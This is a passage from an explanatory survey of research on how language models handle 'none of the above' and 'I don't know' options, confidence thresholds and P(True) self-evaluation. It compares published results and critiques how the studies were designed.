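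They also report that 57% of GPT-4o-mini's responses matched its previous choice, in a passage that seems to mix results from college mathematics with results from all subjects. The 57% probably counts repeated letters. "None of the above" replaced the right option and took its letter, so a model that first chose (B) correctly and then correctly chose "None of the above" at (B) would count as a match. It is unlikely that the model often stuck to a wrong answer, because it could repeat the content of its previous answer only where that answer had been wrong, which was on 11% of the questions overall.

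*When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) found the same pattern in six models that answer questions about videos. Removing the right answer hardly changed the probability the models gave their chosen option, and they usually gave "None of the above" a probability near zero.

Decision models such as Jev also stay fairly confident when no choice is right. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) gave them lists with no correct choice. When the lists had no "none of the above" choice, the models' average confidence was 0.49 to 0.71 on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. It was 0.74 to 0.87 on MetaTool, which is about selecting software tools, and on ECtHR, a set of cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

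### Why models choose a wrong option instead

Wang and colleagues propose that models choose the least incorrect option, without treating it as the only correct one. They turned each option into a separate true/false question, again using only questions that the models had answered correctly in every order. On MMLU, Llama 3 70B accepted 97% of the right options but rejected only 42% of the wrong ones. They also took questions that the models had answered wrongly and replaced the chosen option with meaningless text. The models then chose the right option 31% to 58% of the time. Random guessing among the other three options would be right 33% of the time, so the right answer had probably been the second choice in some cases.

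The true/false result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model may tend to answer "true" whether or not the option is right. Song and colleagues found an extreme case in Gemma 7B, which accepted 98% of right answers to maths problems but rejected only 10% of wrong ones. Wang and colleagues also report that the models' confidence in wrong options was 84% to 99% of their confidence in right ones, but this counts only the wrong options that a model had accepted, which would naturally have high confidence scores.

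Better evidence comes from problems where the model's written reasoning shows which answer it reached. When "Something else" was always the correct option, GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly on 80% of the maths problems but chose it on only 17%. Song and colleagues found that models often picked the number closest to their own result. GPT-4o chose "Something else" on 98% of the problems, more than the 92% it solved without options. Part of this score may be luck, because a model that miscalculates can also find that its result isn't listed and choose "Something else". On a set of logic puzzles, GPT-4o chose the correct option 84% of the time but reasoned correctly only 42% of the time.

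Models also choose "none of the above" much less often when the wrong options are plausible. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, the decision models chose it for 93% to 100% of lists when the other choices were drawn at random from the dataset. The rate fell to between 79% and 88% with HotpotQA's own distractors, and to between 7% and 37% on ECtHR. These results suggest that the models judge the options relative to each other and choose "none of the above" only when nothing else in the list fits.

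They also count against the idea that models avoid the option mainly because it has no content related to the question, since its wording was the same in every list. Lack of content may still matter in smaller models. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, Qwen2.5-7B chose a correct "None of the Above" only 3.2% of the time and a popular name 67.5% of the time. In a test without a printed "none of the above" option, Wang and colleagues also replaced the right option with meaningless text and told the models that they could reply "no answer". GPT-4o did so on about 60% of the questions, about as often as it had chosen the printed option when given no solved examples.

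Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models learn to avoid "none of the above" because it is common in exam questions but rarely right. They didn't count how often it is right in training text. They point to scores far below chance, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo's 9%, but a model that always chose the most plausible of the other options would also score below chance.

Kim and Jung give more direct evidence that expectations matter by varying the instructions. When the prompt described only the scoring, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on 31% of the questions it had reliably solved. The rate was 33% when the prompt also told the model to abstain if uncertain, and 9% when it mentioned that there might be no valid option. For GPT-4.1-nano, the three figures were 76%, 65% and 46%. Many of the errors therefore seem to come from assuming that one of the options must be right. Mentioning that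 there might be no valid option might make models abstain even when the right answer is there, which this test can't detect.

Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions with "None of the above" as either a right or a wrong option. Accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% on questions where that option was right, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% on questions where it was wrong. The average of the two rose by about ten points, so the training did more than make the model choose that option more often.

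Memorized answers are another possible cause. A model that has seen a benchmark question with its answer can recognize the answer's text, which doesn't help once that text is removed. Sánchez Salido and colleagues found an average loss of 57% on the public MMLU and 50% on the private UNED-Access 2024, both in English. The larger loss on the public benchmark fits this explanation, but the two sets of questions also differ in subject and difficulty. The average loss was slightly smaller in each dataset's original language. On MMLU it was 56.9% in the original English and 58.4% in Spanish, and on UNED-Access it was 49.8% in the original Spanish and 50.2% in English. The researchers claim that losses were larger in the original language, which models are more likely to have seen, but these differences are too small to support either conclusion.

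Finally, replacing the right option with "None of the above" can make a question ambiguous. One MMLU question asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. Once "a fetus" is removed, "an embryo" becomes tempting because it is the preceding stage of development. Tam and colleagues used GPT-4o to remove questions like this. It rated an average of 73% of questions in science and maths subjects as suitable, but only 50% in the social sciences. Its labels agreed with people's on 72% of a sample of 200 questions, so some unsuitable questions probably remained.

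Ambiguous questions could explain part of the difference between subjects. Accuracy fell by 18% in college mathematics and by 66% in business ethics, according to the main text (the abstract gives smaller figures for both). Many ethics questions ask for the best of several defensible answers, so choosing the second best when the best is missing isn't clearly a mistake. But ambiguity can't explain why GPT-3.5 calculated a number correctly and then chose a different one.

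### Comparison with human test-takers

People also do worse when "none of the above" is the right answer. Tam and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by DiBattista and colleagues in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42%. This is a loss of about a third, compared with about half for the 28 models. The students and the models answered different questions, so the difference in their losses may have little to do with how they judge the options. Tam and colleagues also compare the effect to police line-ups, where witnesses often pick someone even if the culprit isn't there.

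Teachers also worry about the opposite error, where a student gets credit for "none of the above" without knowing the answer. A student who reaches a wrong answer that isn't listed will choose that option and be marked right. GPT-4o's results on the logic puzzles suggest that language models can get undeserved credit in the same way.

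## Does an "I don't know" option reveal what a model does not know?

An answer key can mark "none of the above" right or wrong, but not "I don't know", which is a claim about the model rather than the options. The only way to check an "I don't know" is to find out what the model would have answered without that option.

Some opt-out options have yet another meaning. In a logic problem, "Unknown" usually means that the given facts don't determine the answer, which can be true even if the model reasons perfectly. Studies of opting out often mix these meanings, which makes their results harder to interpret.

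### Adding "Unknown" to answerable questions

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), Ling, Liu and colleagues added an "Unknown" option to questions that all had a right answer. They used 1,000 true/false questions from two logic datasets, FLD (artificial facts and conclusions) and FOLIO (premises in ordinary English), and 500 four-option questions each from ARC, MMLU, MedQA and LogiQA. Three models reasoned step by step before answering. The figures below come from a 2026 revision of the paper. The table includes LogiQA because it was the hardest of the four-option sets.

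| Model | Questions | Accuracy without "Unknown" | Accuracy with "Unknown" | Chose "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FLD (true/false) | 78% | 53% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FOLIO (true/false) | 87% | 75% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | LogiQA (four options) | 73% | 69% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FLD (true/false) | 62% | 23% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FOLIO (true/false) | 84% | 72% | 22% |
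| GPT-5.4-nano | LogiQA (four options) | 51% | 50% | 6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FLD (true/false) | 77% | 54% | 39% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FOLIO (true/false) | 88% | 79% | 15% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | LogiQA (four options) | 70% | 68% | 7% |

On the true/false questions, accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. On the four-option questions, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. The models ran on a partner company's servers, and Ling and colleagues warn that these versions performed very differently from the public ones.

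The researchers call this effect abstention inflation and tested several possible causes. Labelling the answers (A) True, (B) False and (C) Unknown changed the abstention rate by only 1.7 points on average, so the letters don't explain why multiple-choice questions were almost unaffected. Replacing "Unknown" with "Indeterminate" or "I don't know" made no significant difference. Even the unrelated words "Triangular" and "Cerulean" kept the rate within 6.2 points of the original. One model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

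Ling and colleagues conclude that an extra option triggers abstention, whatever the option says, but their prompts allow a simpler explanation. When they added the option to the FLD questions, they also changed the instruction to ask whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined". They kept this wording when they replaced "Unknown" with "Cerulean", so models could sensibly choose "Cerulean" as the only label left for "undetermined". They did not change the instruction for the multiple-choice questions. Testing the original true/false instruction with an extra random word would separate the two explanations.

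### Difficulty or format?

GPT-5.4-nano chose "Unknown" four times as often on FOLIO's true/false questions as on LogiQA's four-option questions, although it scored 84% on FOLIO and 51% on LogiQA. Greater difficulty therefore doesn't explain the extra "Unknown" answers. A random guess is more likely to be right with two options than with four, but accuracy is still higher on FOLIO after correcting for this. If the model guessed at random whenever it couldn't work out the answer, it worked out about 68% of the FOLIO answers and 34% of the LogiQA answers.

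Within one kind of question, difficulty does affect how often models choose "Unknown". On FLD, they chose it more often when the proof needed more steps (a rank correlation of 0.32), though the rate could exceed 20% even for proofs of one to three steps.

The meaning of "Unknown" probably explains much of the contrast. In a logic problem, a model that overlooks a proof is in the same position as one facing a question with no proof, so it naturally concludes "Unknown". In one FLD question, GPT-5.4-nano had to decide whether "Kendra is presidential" followed from a list of facts. It linked five facts into a proof when "Unknown" wasn't an option, but when it was, the model missed an intermediate step and concluded that the facts didn't settle the question. On a four-option question, a model that can't work out the answer can still choose the most plausible option.

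Choosing "Unknown" is also somewhat informative. The models chose it 85.1% of the time on 600 other logic questions whose facts didn't settle the answer, compared with 34.5% on the answerable ones.

Ling and colleagues then took the answerable questions that the models had marked "Unknown" and made the models choose true or false. The models were right 66% of the time. If a model knows a share *α* of these answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is *α* + (1 − *α*)/2, so 66% accuracy implies that the models knew about 32% of the answers. This estimate may be too high, because the follow-up message told the models that the question could be reasoned out and gave them a second attempt.

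The models were right on 91% of the questions they answered, so they tended to decline the harder ones. When asked why they had declined, they answered in at least 94.6% of cases that the question was unanswerable, rather than too difficult for them. Ling and colleagues see this as a failure of self-knowledge, but the explanation also matches the literal meaning of the option the models had chosen.

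Instruction tuning seems to make small models choose "Unknown" more often. In Google's Gemma 4 family, the tuned versions of the two smallest models did so more often than the base versions, but the difference largely disappeared in the two larger models.

### Does confidence predict opting out?

If an opt-out reflects a lack of knowledge, a model should use it mainly on questions where its confidence was already low. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option questions with no opt-out. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the number of the option it chose, softened by a temperature fitted on other questions. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for declining.

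GPT-4o originally answered 63.7% of the questions correctly. With the opt-out, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and declined 56.6%. The researchers modelled the probability of declining as

$$P(\text{decline}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_C C + \beta_D D)}},$$

where *C* is the earlier confidence and *D* is the share of 20 runs, with the options shuffled, in which GPT-4o answered the question correctly. A high *D* therefore means an easy question. Including *D* tests whether the model declines questions that are hard in general, whatever its confidence on this occasion.

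Confidence was by far the better predictor. Its coefficient was −4.87 in a regression without *D*, and adding *D* barely improved the fit (p = 0.053). GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of 77%. The fitted curve implies that it declined about 79% of questions at 50% confidence and about 34% at 90%. The other three models in the main analysis gave similar results, although the rate of declining ranged from 27% to 82%. The researchers excluded Llama 3.1 70B because it declined only 4% of questions.

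However, confidence explained only a modest part of GPT-4o's decisions (a pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 0 means no improvement over a constant rate). GPT-4o was right on 69.1% of the questions it chose to answer, only about five points above its accuracy on the full set. If it mostly kept its earlier choices, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined.

The confidence scores could have supported much better choices about which questions to answer. Their AUROC was 0.90 on the calibration questions, so if the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, keeping the most confident 43% of answers would give an accuracy of about 94%. The prompt may have contributed to the poor choices. It included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, which wasn't true, and that it was better to be safe than sorry. The fifth option therefore combined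 "none of the above" with "I don't know", and the warning encouraged the model to use it.

### The evidence for a causal link

A correlation can't show that confidence causes the decision, so Kumaran and colleagues also changed the internal state of Gemma 3 27B, using a technique called activation steering. They took 25 questions where the model strongly preferred its answer to the opt-out and 25 where the preference was weak. The model's answers to all 50 were correct. The researchers used the difference between the two groups' average internal states as a direction, which they added to or subtracted from the model's state while it processed 500 other questions.

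Gemma normally declined 28.2% of these questions. Steering towards high confidence cut this to 7.0%, and steering towards low confidence raised it to 66.5%, so the direction affects whether Gemma declines.

It is less clear that the direction represents confidence that an answer is right. The researchers chose the two groups by the gap between the probability of the most probable answer and that of the opt-out, so the direction may partly represent a preference for opting out. Their estimate that 67% of the effect passed through confidence has the same problem, because they measured confidence by the shift in that gap, and a model that always picks its most probable option declines whenever the gap is negative. Steering also did little to help the model choose which questions to answer. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% when it answered a third of the full set and 53.7%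 when it answered 93%.

### A changed answer as a sign of uncertainty

In the *Second Guess* method (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026), a model answers a four-option question, then answers it again with "I don't know" inserted at a random position among the options. The method counts the question as declined if the answer changes at all, even to another of the original options. It requires two runs and no access to token probabilities.

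The researchers tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. Composite risk, the share of questions that end in a wrong answer or in the loss of a right one, fell from 40.3% to 29.4%. Simply offering "I don't know" in a single prompt reduced it by only 2.3 points.

Across the 1,600 pairs of answers, the models switched to the added "I don't know" option only 32 times and to a different ordinary option 439 times. When either change was treated as a sign of error, the method flagged half of the originally wrong answers and 16% of the right ones.

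So the method mostly detects unstable answers. Inserting an option also moves the options after it to new letters, which alone can change an answer. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal didn't compare their method with reshuffling the original four options, so the wording "I don't know" may not be necessary.

The strongest baseline compared with Second Guess asks the model whether its answer is right and declines the question if the model answers no. This reduced composite risk by 7.7 points, but the published figures seem to leave out the correct answers it discarded. On CommonsenseQA, for example, Llama 3.1 8B declined 33 questions with this baseline. It had originally got only 20 wrong, so it declined at least 13 that it had answered correctly. The advantage of Second Guess is therefore probably larger than reported.

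### When is it rational to decline?

Whether declining makes sense depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L* points. As with Kim and Jung's scoring, answering pays if its average score, *p* − *L*(1 − *p*), is positive, so the probability *p* of being right must satisfy

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

For *L* = 3, the threshold is 3/4. An answer with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.2 points on average, and one with an 80% chance gains 0.2. With no penalty, as in ordinary accuracy scoring, the threshold is zero, so a model should always guess. GPT-4o's 77% turning point would be right for a penalty of about 3.3, though Kumaran and colleagues did not state one.

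The same researchers also told models to decline if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose. In a fit to its responses, the threshold at which it declined half the time was about 1.80 × confidence − 97.6. At 80% confidence this is about 46%, whereas a model that followed the instruction would switch at 80%. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, notes that GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions even at a threshold of 10%. It should have answered them all, because random guesses among four options would be right 25% of the time.

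Moon tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on free-form factual questions. The prompt gave a threshold *t* and a scoring rule that awarded 1 point for a right answer, *t* for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − *t* gives the earlier rule with *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*), so *t* = 0.75 corresponds to a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer. In half of the tests, the prompt also included an instruction to reply only with the answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often models declined the same 500 questions, and includes 14-billion-parameter models from an additional test.

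| Model | No rule | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.9 | Extra line, no rule | Extra line, *t* = 0.5 | Extra line, *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 12% | 80% | 68% | 58% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 2% | 8% | 3% | 23% | 82% | 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 19% | 19% | 42% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 14B | 6% | 17% | 14% | 18% | 38% | 41% |
| Average of the 12 versions | 4% | 24% | 19% | 54% | 93% | 92% |

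At a threshold of *t* = 0.75, the extra line raised the average rate of declining from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 hardly changed the rate when the prompt included the line, and lowered the rate by 5.5 percentage points when it didn't. Kim and Jung's penalties had similarly little effect.

A flat rate could be rational if a model thinks that nearly all its answers have less than a 50% chance of being right. But Moon found decisions that no fixed belief can justify. Without the extra line, the 12 versions declined an average of 13.5% of the questions at one threshold and answered them at a higher one. (A threshold might change a model's beliefs, which the experiment can't rule out.)

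The models may also fail to apply the rule even when they are told the probability. Moon showed them their own answer, stated the chance that it was right, and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04. Qwen3-14B reached 0.46, but the rate at which it declined to answer in the ordinary test rose by only about three points.

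A program can apply the threshold instead. Moon took the answers that the models gave when they weren't allowed to decline, and kept those whose P(True), recalibrated on labelled questions, was above *t*. At *t* = 0.5 this kept 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were correct. With the extra line, the models answered only 7% of the questions, with 82% accuracy, and had a much lower overall score. The program's advantage depended on suitable calibration data. When P(True) was recalibrated on TriviaQA, the program did worse at *t* = 0.75 on the rarer facts of PopQA than the models did with the extra line.

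These results cover models with up to 32 billion parameters. Moon reports that four frontier models in an earlier study did decline to answer more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored lower than they would have by declining every question.

### Which answers does an opt-out withhold?

An opt-out rate measures how often a model declines to answer under a particular prompt. It can't show how much the model knows, since one line in Moon's prompt more than quadrupled the rate without changing the model or the questions. To tell whether a model declines the questions it would get wrong, researchers also need its answer to each declined question.

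In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) ask the model for a best guess after every "I don't know". They then calculate the share of wrong answers that the model withheld and the share of right answers that it gave. They add the two shares and subtract 1, which gives a score of 0 if declining is unrelated to being right, and 1 if the model withholds every wrong answer and no right one.

The table shows this score for the experiments above and for two models that Zong and colleagues told to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The first three rows are calculated from published totals. The GPT-4o row is approximate because its calculation assumes the model kept its earlier choice whenever it answered.

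| Experiment | Declined | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" on true/false questions, three models | 35% | 66% | 72% | 0.38 |
| Fifth option on SimpleQA, GPT-4o | 57% | 63% | 47% | 0.10 |
| Second Guess, four small models | 29% | 50% | 84% | 0.34 |
| "I don't know" on PopQA, GPT-5 mini | 71% | 88% | 47% | 0.35 |
| "I don't know" on PopQA, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 30% | 47% | 84% | 0.31 |

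GPT-5 mini declined more than twice as often as Gemini, but the two were about equally good at choosing what to decline. With the same instruction, Llama 3 8B declined 99.8% of the questions, which shows almost nothing about what it knew.

Lucky guesses lower the maximum score. Suppose a model knows 60 of 100 answers and declines exactly the other 40. On true/false questions, it would guess about 20 of those 40 correctly if forced to answer, so it seems to have withheld 20 right answers and scores only 0.75. With four options, it would score 0.86. Lucky guesses are rare on free-form questions, so the maximum there is higher. GPT-5 mini's 0.35 on free-form questions is therefore further below the maximum for that format than its 0.38 on true/false questions.

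## What changes when the model is asked whether an answer is true or false?

An "I don't know" option produces only one decision per question. P(True) gives a graded score to a particular answer, so a program can choose the cut-off afterwards. It also needs no list of options, and Kadavath and colleagues introduced it to extend the good calibration found on lettered multiple-choice questions to free-form ones.

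### From a proposed answer to a score

The researcher samples an answer, shows it to the model in a new prompt with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and reads the probabilities the model assigns to the two letters.

Asking whether an answer is true or false turns it into a two-option question whose options cover every possibility. In the earlier example of the obscure treaty, the letter for 1731 had a probability of 0.71 because the list left out most other years. "False" includes all of those years, so a calibrated P(True) for 1731 would be 0.10. The method also avoids surface-form competition. "Washington" and "George Washington" can both score near 1 because each has its own prompt, so they don't share probability. Long answers aren't penalized for their length either, since the model only has to produce the label.

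Because each answer is judged in a separate prompt, the scores of different answers also don't have to add up to one. When several answers are correct, they should all score high, as acetaminophen and ibuprofen should for a question about headache drugs. When only one answer can be correct, a total above one shows that some scores are too high. For example, a model that scores Canberra 0.9, Sydney 0.5 and Melbourne 0.2 as the capital of Australia has a total of 1.6. A low total can be a useful sign that the right answer hasn't been proposed yet. The method requires one extra run for every answer.

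### Benchmark options and the model's own samples

Kadavath and colleagues first tried the format on multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench. They turned each question into two true/false items, one with the right option and one with a randomly chosen wrong option. As noted earlier, the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on these items except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Accuracy and calibration both improved with model size.

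These items were easier than free-form answers in two ways. A random wrong option can be absurd (the paper's example question offers Michael Jackson as the first US president). Also, exactly half of the items were true, and calibration depends on that share. Suppose a model gives 0.75 to a certain kind of answer, and three quarters of those answers are true, or odds of 3 to 1. On a harder task where only 20% of all answers are right, the odds fall by a factor of four, to 3 to 4, so answers of the same kind are right 43% of the time. If the model still gives them 0.75, its score is 32 points too high, although it ranks the answers as well as before.

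The researchers then had the models judge their own samples on trivia questions, missing words in passages (Lambada), arithmetic, school maths problems (GSM8K) and short Python programs (HumanEval). They called the first condition zero-shot, although its prompt, the first they tried, contained six hand-written examples, three true and three false. In this condition, P(True) was typically near 50% and poorly calibrated. On arithmetic, almost all of the samples scored above 0.5. The largest model's scores still clearly separated right samples from wrong ones, so they were useful despite their poor calibration.

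Adding 20 solved examples from the same task to the prompt improved calibration much more than AUROC. The examples probably showed the model how often proposed answers on that task were right. As in the calculation above, that knowledge can correct the scale of the scores without changing their order. The six hand-written examples gave better results than the 20 on the maths and programming tasks, perhaps because answers to those tasks are long.

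When the 52-billion-parameter model gave one of its sampled answers more than a 50% chance of being true, that answer was far more likely to be right than its samples in general. This advantage grew with model size, and the researchers conclude that the ability to check answers improves faster than the ability to produce them. Brier scores are harder to compare across model sizes because the small models got almost every answer wrong on some tasks, so they could score well by rating everything near zero. Showing a model several of its other samples before it judged an answer also improved its judgments, mainly for short answers.

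### Why a model's own samples are hard to judge

Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own samples may lie close to its decision boundary, where it can barely distinguish valid answers from invalid ones. A model rarely generates an answer that it would rate as absurd, so even its wrong samples tend to be ones it would rate as plausible. They add that a model may simply be overconfident about its own samples.

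Models of each size also judged samples from models of every other size. Larger models were better judges, and models of all sizes found samples from smaller models easier to judge. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the samples themselves. If models struggled only because they were judging their own samples, a 3-billion-parameter judge would find samples from a 12-billion and a 52-billion model equally easy, since it wrote neither. Large models' mistakes are probably more convincing than the crude ones small models make, which any judge can spot.

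### The same answer from the user or from the assistant

The base models of 2022 had no marker to show who wrote a proposed answer, but chat templates do. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether this attribution alone changes a model's confidence. They gave six instruction-tuned models an MMLU question with its four options and an answer letter, then asked how confident the model was in that answer. The letter was in the assistant's message in one version and in the user's message in the other. They tested all four letters for each question, so the researchers inserted the assistant's answers, only one of which the model would have chosen itself.

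The models were more confident when the answer came from the assistant. The average increase was 16 points for P(True), 18 points for a stated percentage and 27 points for a seven-step verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". For P(True), the increase ranged from 7 points for Qwen3 30B to 31 points for Gemma 3 4B, but Qwen3 30B had the largest increase for the stated percentage, at 35 points.

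The table shows the average ECE of the six models. The rows without a chat template use one plain prompt.

| Version | P(True) | Percentage | Verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no template | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Tuned model, no template | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Tuned model, template, answer from assistant | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Tuned model, template, answer from user | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.24 |

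Instruction tuning caused most of the loss in calibration. The chat template made calibration slightly worse when the answer was in the assistant's message, but improved it when the answer was in the user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore recommend moving a model's answer into a user message before asking about it. They explain the effect as a kind of self-consistency, in which the model treats having given an answer as evidence that it is correct. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would instead raise confidence in the user's answers.

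The four options exclude each other, so the confidence scores for each question should total 100%. The average P(True) total was about 135% for the user's answers and 198% for the assistant's. For stated percentages, the totals were about 243% and 315%. (The paper gives only the lowest and highest totals. Matching them to the methods requires the average differences above.)

Moving the answer may help less in ordinary use than these figures suggest. Only a quarter of the judged answers were right, and the models' average confidence was far above 25%, so lowering every score by the same amount would improve both the ECE and the Brier score. These models' own answers to MMLU questions are right 58% to 83% of the time, so the lower confidence could be too low for them. The paper doesn't report AUROC, which would show whether the user's version also separates right answers from wrong ones better.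 Even in the user's version, the average Brier score for P(True) was 0.21, worse than the 0.19 a model would get by giving every option 25%.

The two versions of the percentage and verbal prompts differ in wording as well as in the position of the answer. One version asks about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", which may account for part of the effect. With P(True), confidence increased less on TruthfulQA (9 points) and on MMLU questions without options (8 points), and more on GSM8K (20 points). OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern on MMLU, with increases of 8 points for P(True), 11 for percentages and 22 for the verbal scale.

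### Leaning towards "yes" or "no"

A model may also tend to accept whatever answer the prompt proposes. Llama 3 70B and Gemma 7B seemed to do this when they accepted most of the wrong options. Other models answer "no" too often.

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, measured this tendency in 29 models using 14,320 yes/no questions about what follows from statements with words such as "probably" and "might". One question states that Savir is probably going to be at a party and asks whether he might be there. A model that always answers "yes" gets every question right when "yes" is correct and every question wrong when "no" is correct. The table, calculated from their results, shows both rates for six models.

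| Model | Right when "yes" is correct | Right when "no" is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 94% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 90% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 64% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46% | 80% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 23% | 90% |

Of the 29 models, 15 leaned towards "yes" and 14 towards "no", some only slightly. The direction varied within the Qwen3 family, which leaned towards "yes" with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters and towards "no" with 4, 14 and 32 billion. The 4-billion version had to answer in a restricted format, which may have affected its result. Only nine of the 29 models did better than chance on both kinds of question. A 2025 study by Braun, which the paper cites, found a lean towards "no" in English questions about legal texts.

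These questions test logic, so the sizes of the biases may differ when models judge their own answers. Half of the questions contain a negation, which many models handled badly. Even on the questions without negation, only ten models did better than chance.

In P(True), a constant lean multiplies the odds of "true" by some factor *b*:

$$\frac{P(\text{True})}{1-P(\text{True})} = b \cdot \frac{p}{1-p},$$

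where *p* is the score that the model would give without the lean. With *b* = 5, an answer that deserves 0.75 gets 0.94, and one that deserves 0.25 gets 0.63. Both are now above 0.5, so a program with that cut-off would accept them both. Their order is the same, so AUROC doesn't change, and a correction fitted on labelled answers could undo the shift. Hasan and colleagues cite earlier work that estimates a model's preferred label from a prompt with no content and divides it out, much as PriDe does for option letters.

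In the prompts that Kadavath and colleagues published in 2022, "True" is always option (A), so a model that favours (A) gives higher P(True) values whatever answer it is judging. This letter preference can be mistaken for a tendency to answer "True". Running each prompt again with the labels swapped and averaging the log odds of "True" across the two versions would cancel a pure letter preference, but not a preference for the word "True".

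### The wording of the prompt and the choice of tokens

Small changes to the wording of a yes/no question can reverse the answer. Hasan and colleagues compared questions beginning "Is it incorrect that...?" and "Is it invalid to conclude that...?" with versions that use "not correct" and "not valid". Average accuracy was 52% with "incorrect" and "invalid" and 34% with the "not" versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 79% to 18%, and its share of "yes" answers rose from 24% to 85%. This may be because a question such as "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like a request for agreement. A judging prompt that asks whether an answer is "not correct" would probably have the same problem.

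Milder changes to the prompt have smaller effects that vary by task. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested two prompts on five small open models, one asking whether the proposed answer was correct and the other presenting the task as an audit. On ARC-Challenge, the AUROC of P(True) differed by at most 0.03 between the prompts. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5 1.5B had an AUROC of 0.62 with the audit prompt and 0.55 with the plain one.

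As with option letters, the researcher has to choose between tokens with and without a space before the word. Suppose the next-token probabilities are 0.30 for "True", 0.20 for "True" with a space before it, 0.28 for "False" and 0.02 for "False" with a space before it. The table shows three ways to calculate P(True) from these numbers.

| Tokens the researcher counts | P(True) |
|---|---|
| Only the versions with a space | 0.20 / 0.22 = 0.91 |
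| The likelier version of each word | 0.30 / 0.58 = 0.52 |
| The sum of both versions of each word | 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.63 |

Phalod adds up the variants of "true" and of "false", including uppercase ones. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) uses only the most likely variant of each word. The two methods can therefore give different scores for the same model and prompt.

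The chat template can matter more than any of these choices. Yeom and colleagues measured P(True) for the same 34,560 answers with Qwen3 8B's reasoning mode off and then on, without letting the model write any reasoning. Turning the mode on lowered the median P(True) from 1.00 to 0.52 and the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.57, close to chance. With the mode on, the model would probably have begun its reply with reasoning, so the probabilities of "True" and "False" at that point meant little. The ECE still improved from 0.24 to 0.14 because half of the answers were right, so scores near 0.5 matched the average accuracy even though they barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score worsened from 0.24 to 0.27.

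### Comparison with the likelihood of the answer

A true/false check takes an extra run, so it is worthwhile only if it works better than the probabilities from the first run. Phalod tested this on multiple-choice questions. The models saw the options, and Phalod scored each option's text by its log-probability, either summed over its tokens or averaged. The option with the highest average became the model's answer, and the same model then judged whether that answer was true or false. The table gives the AUROC of each score with the plain prompt.

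| Model | Questions | Average log-probability | P(True) | Summed log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | ARC-Challenge | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Phi-2 | ARC-Challenge | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | ARC-Challenge | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TruthfulQA | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Phi-2 | TruthfulQA | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | TruthfulQA | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
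| TinyLlama 1.1B | TruthfulQA | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

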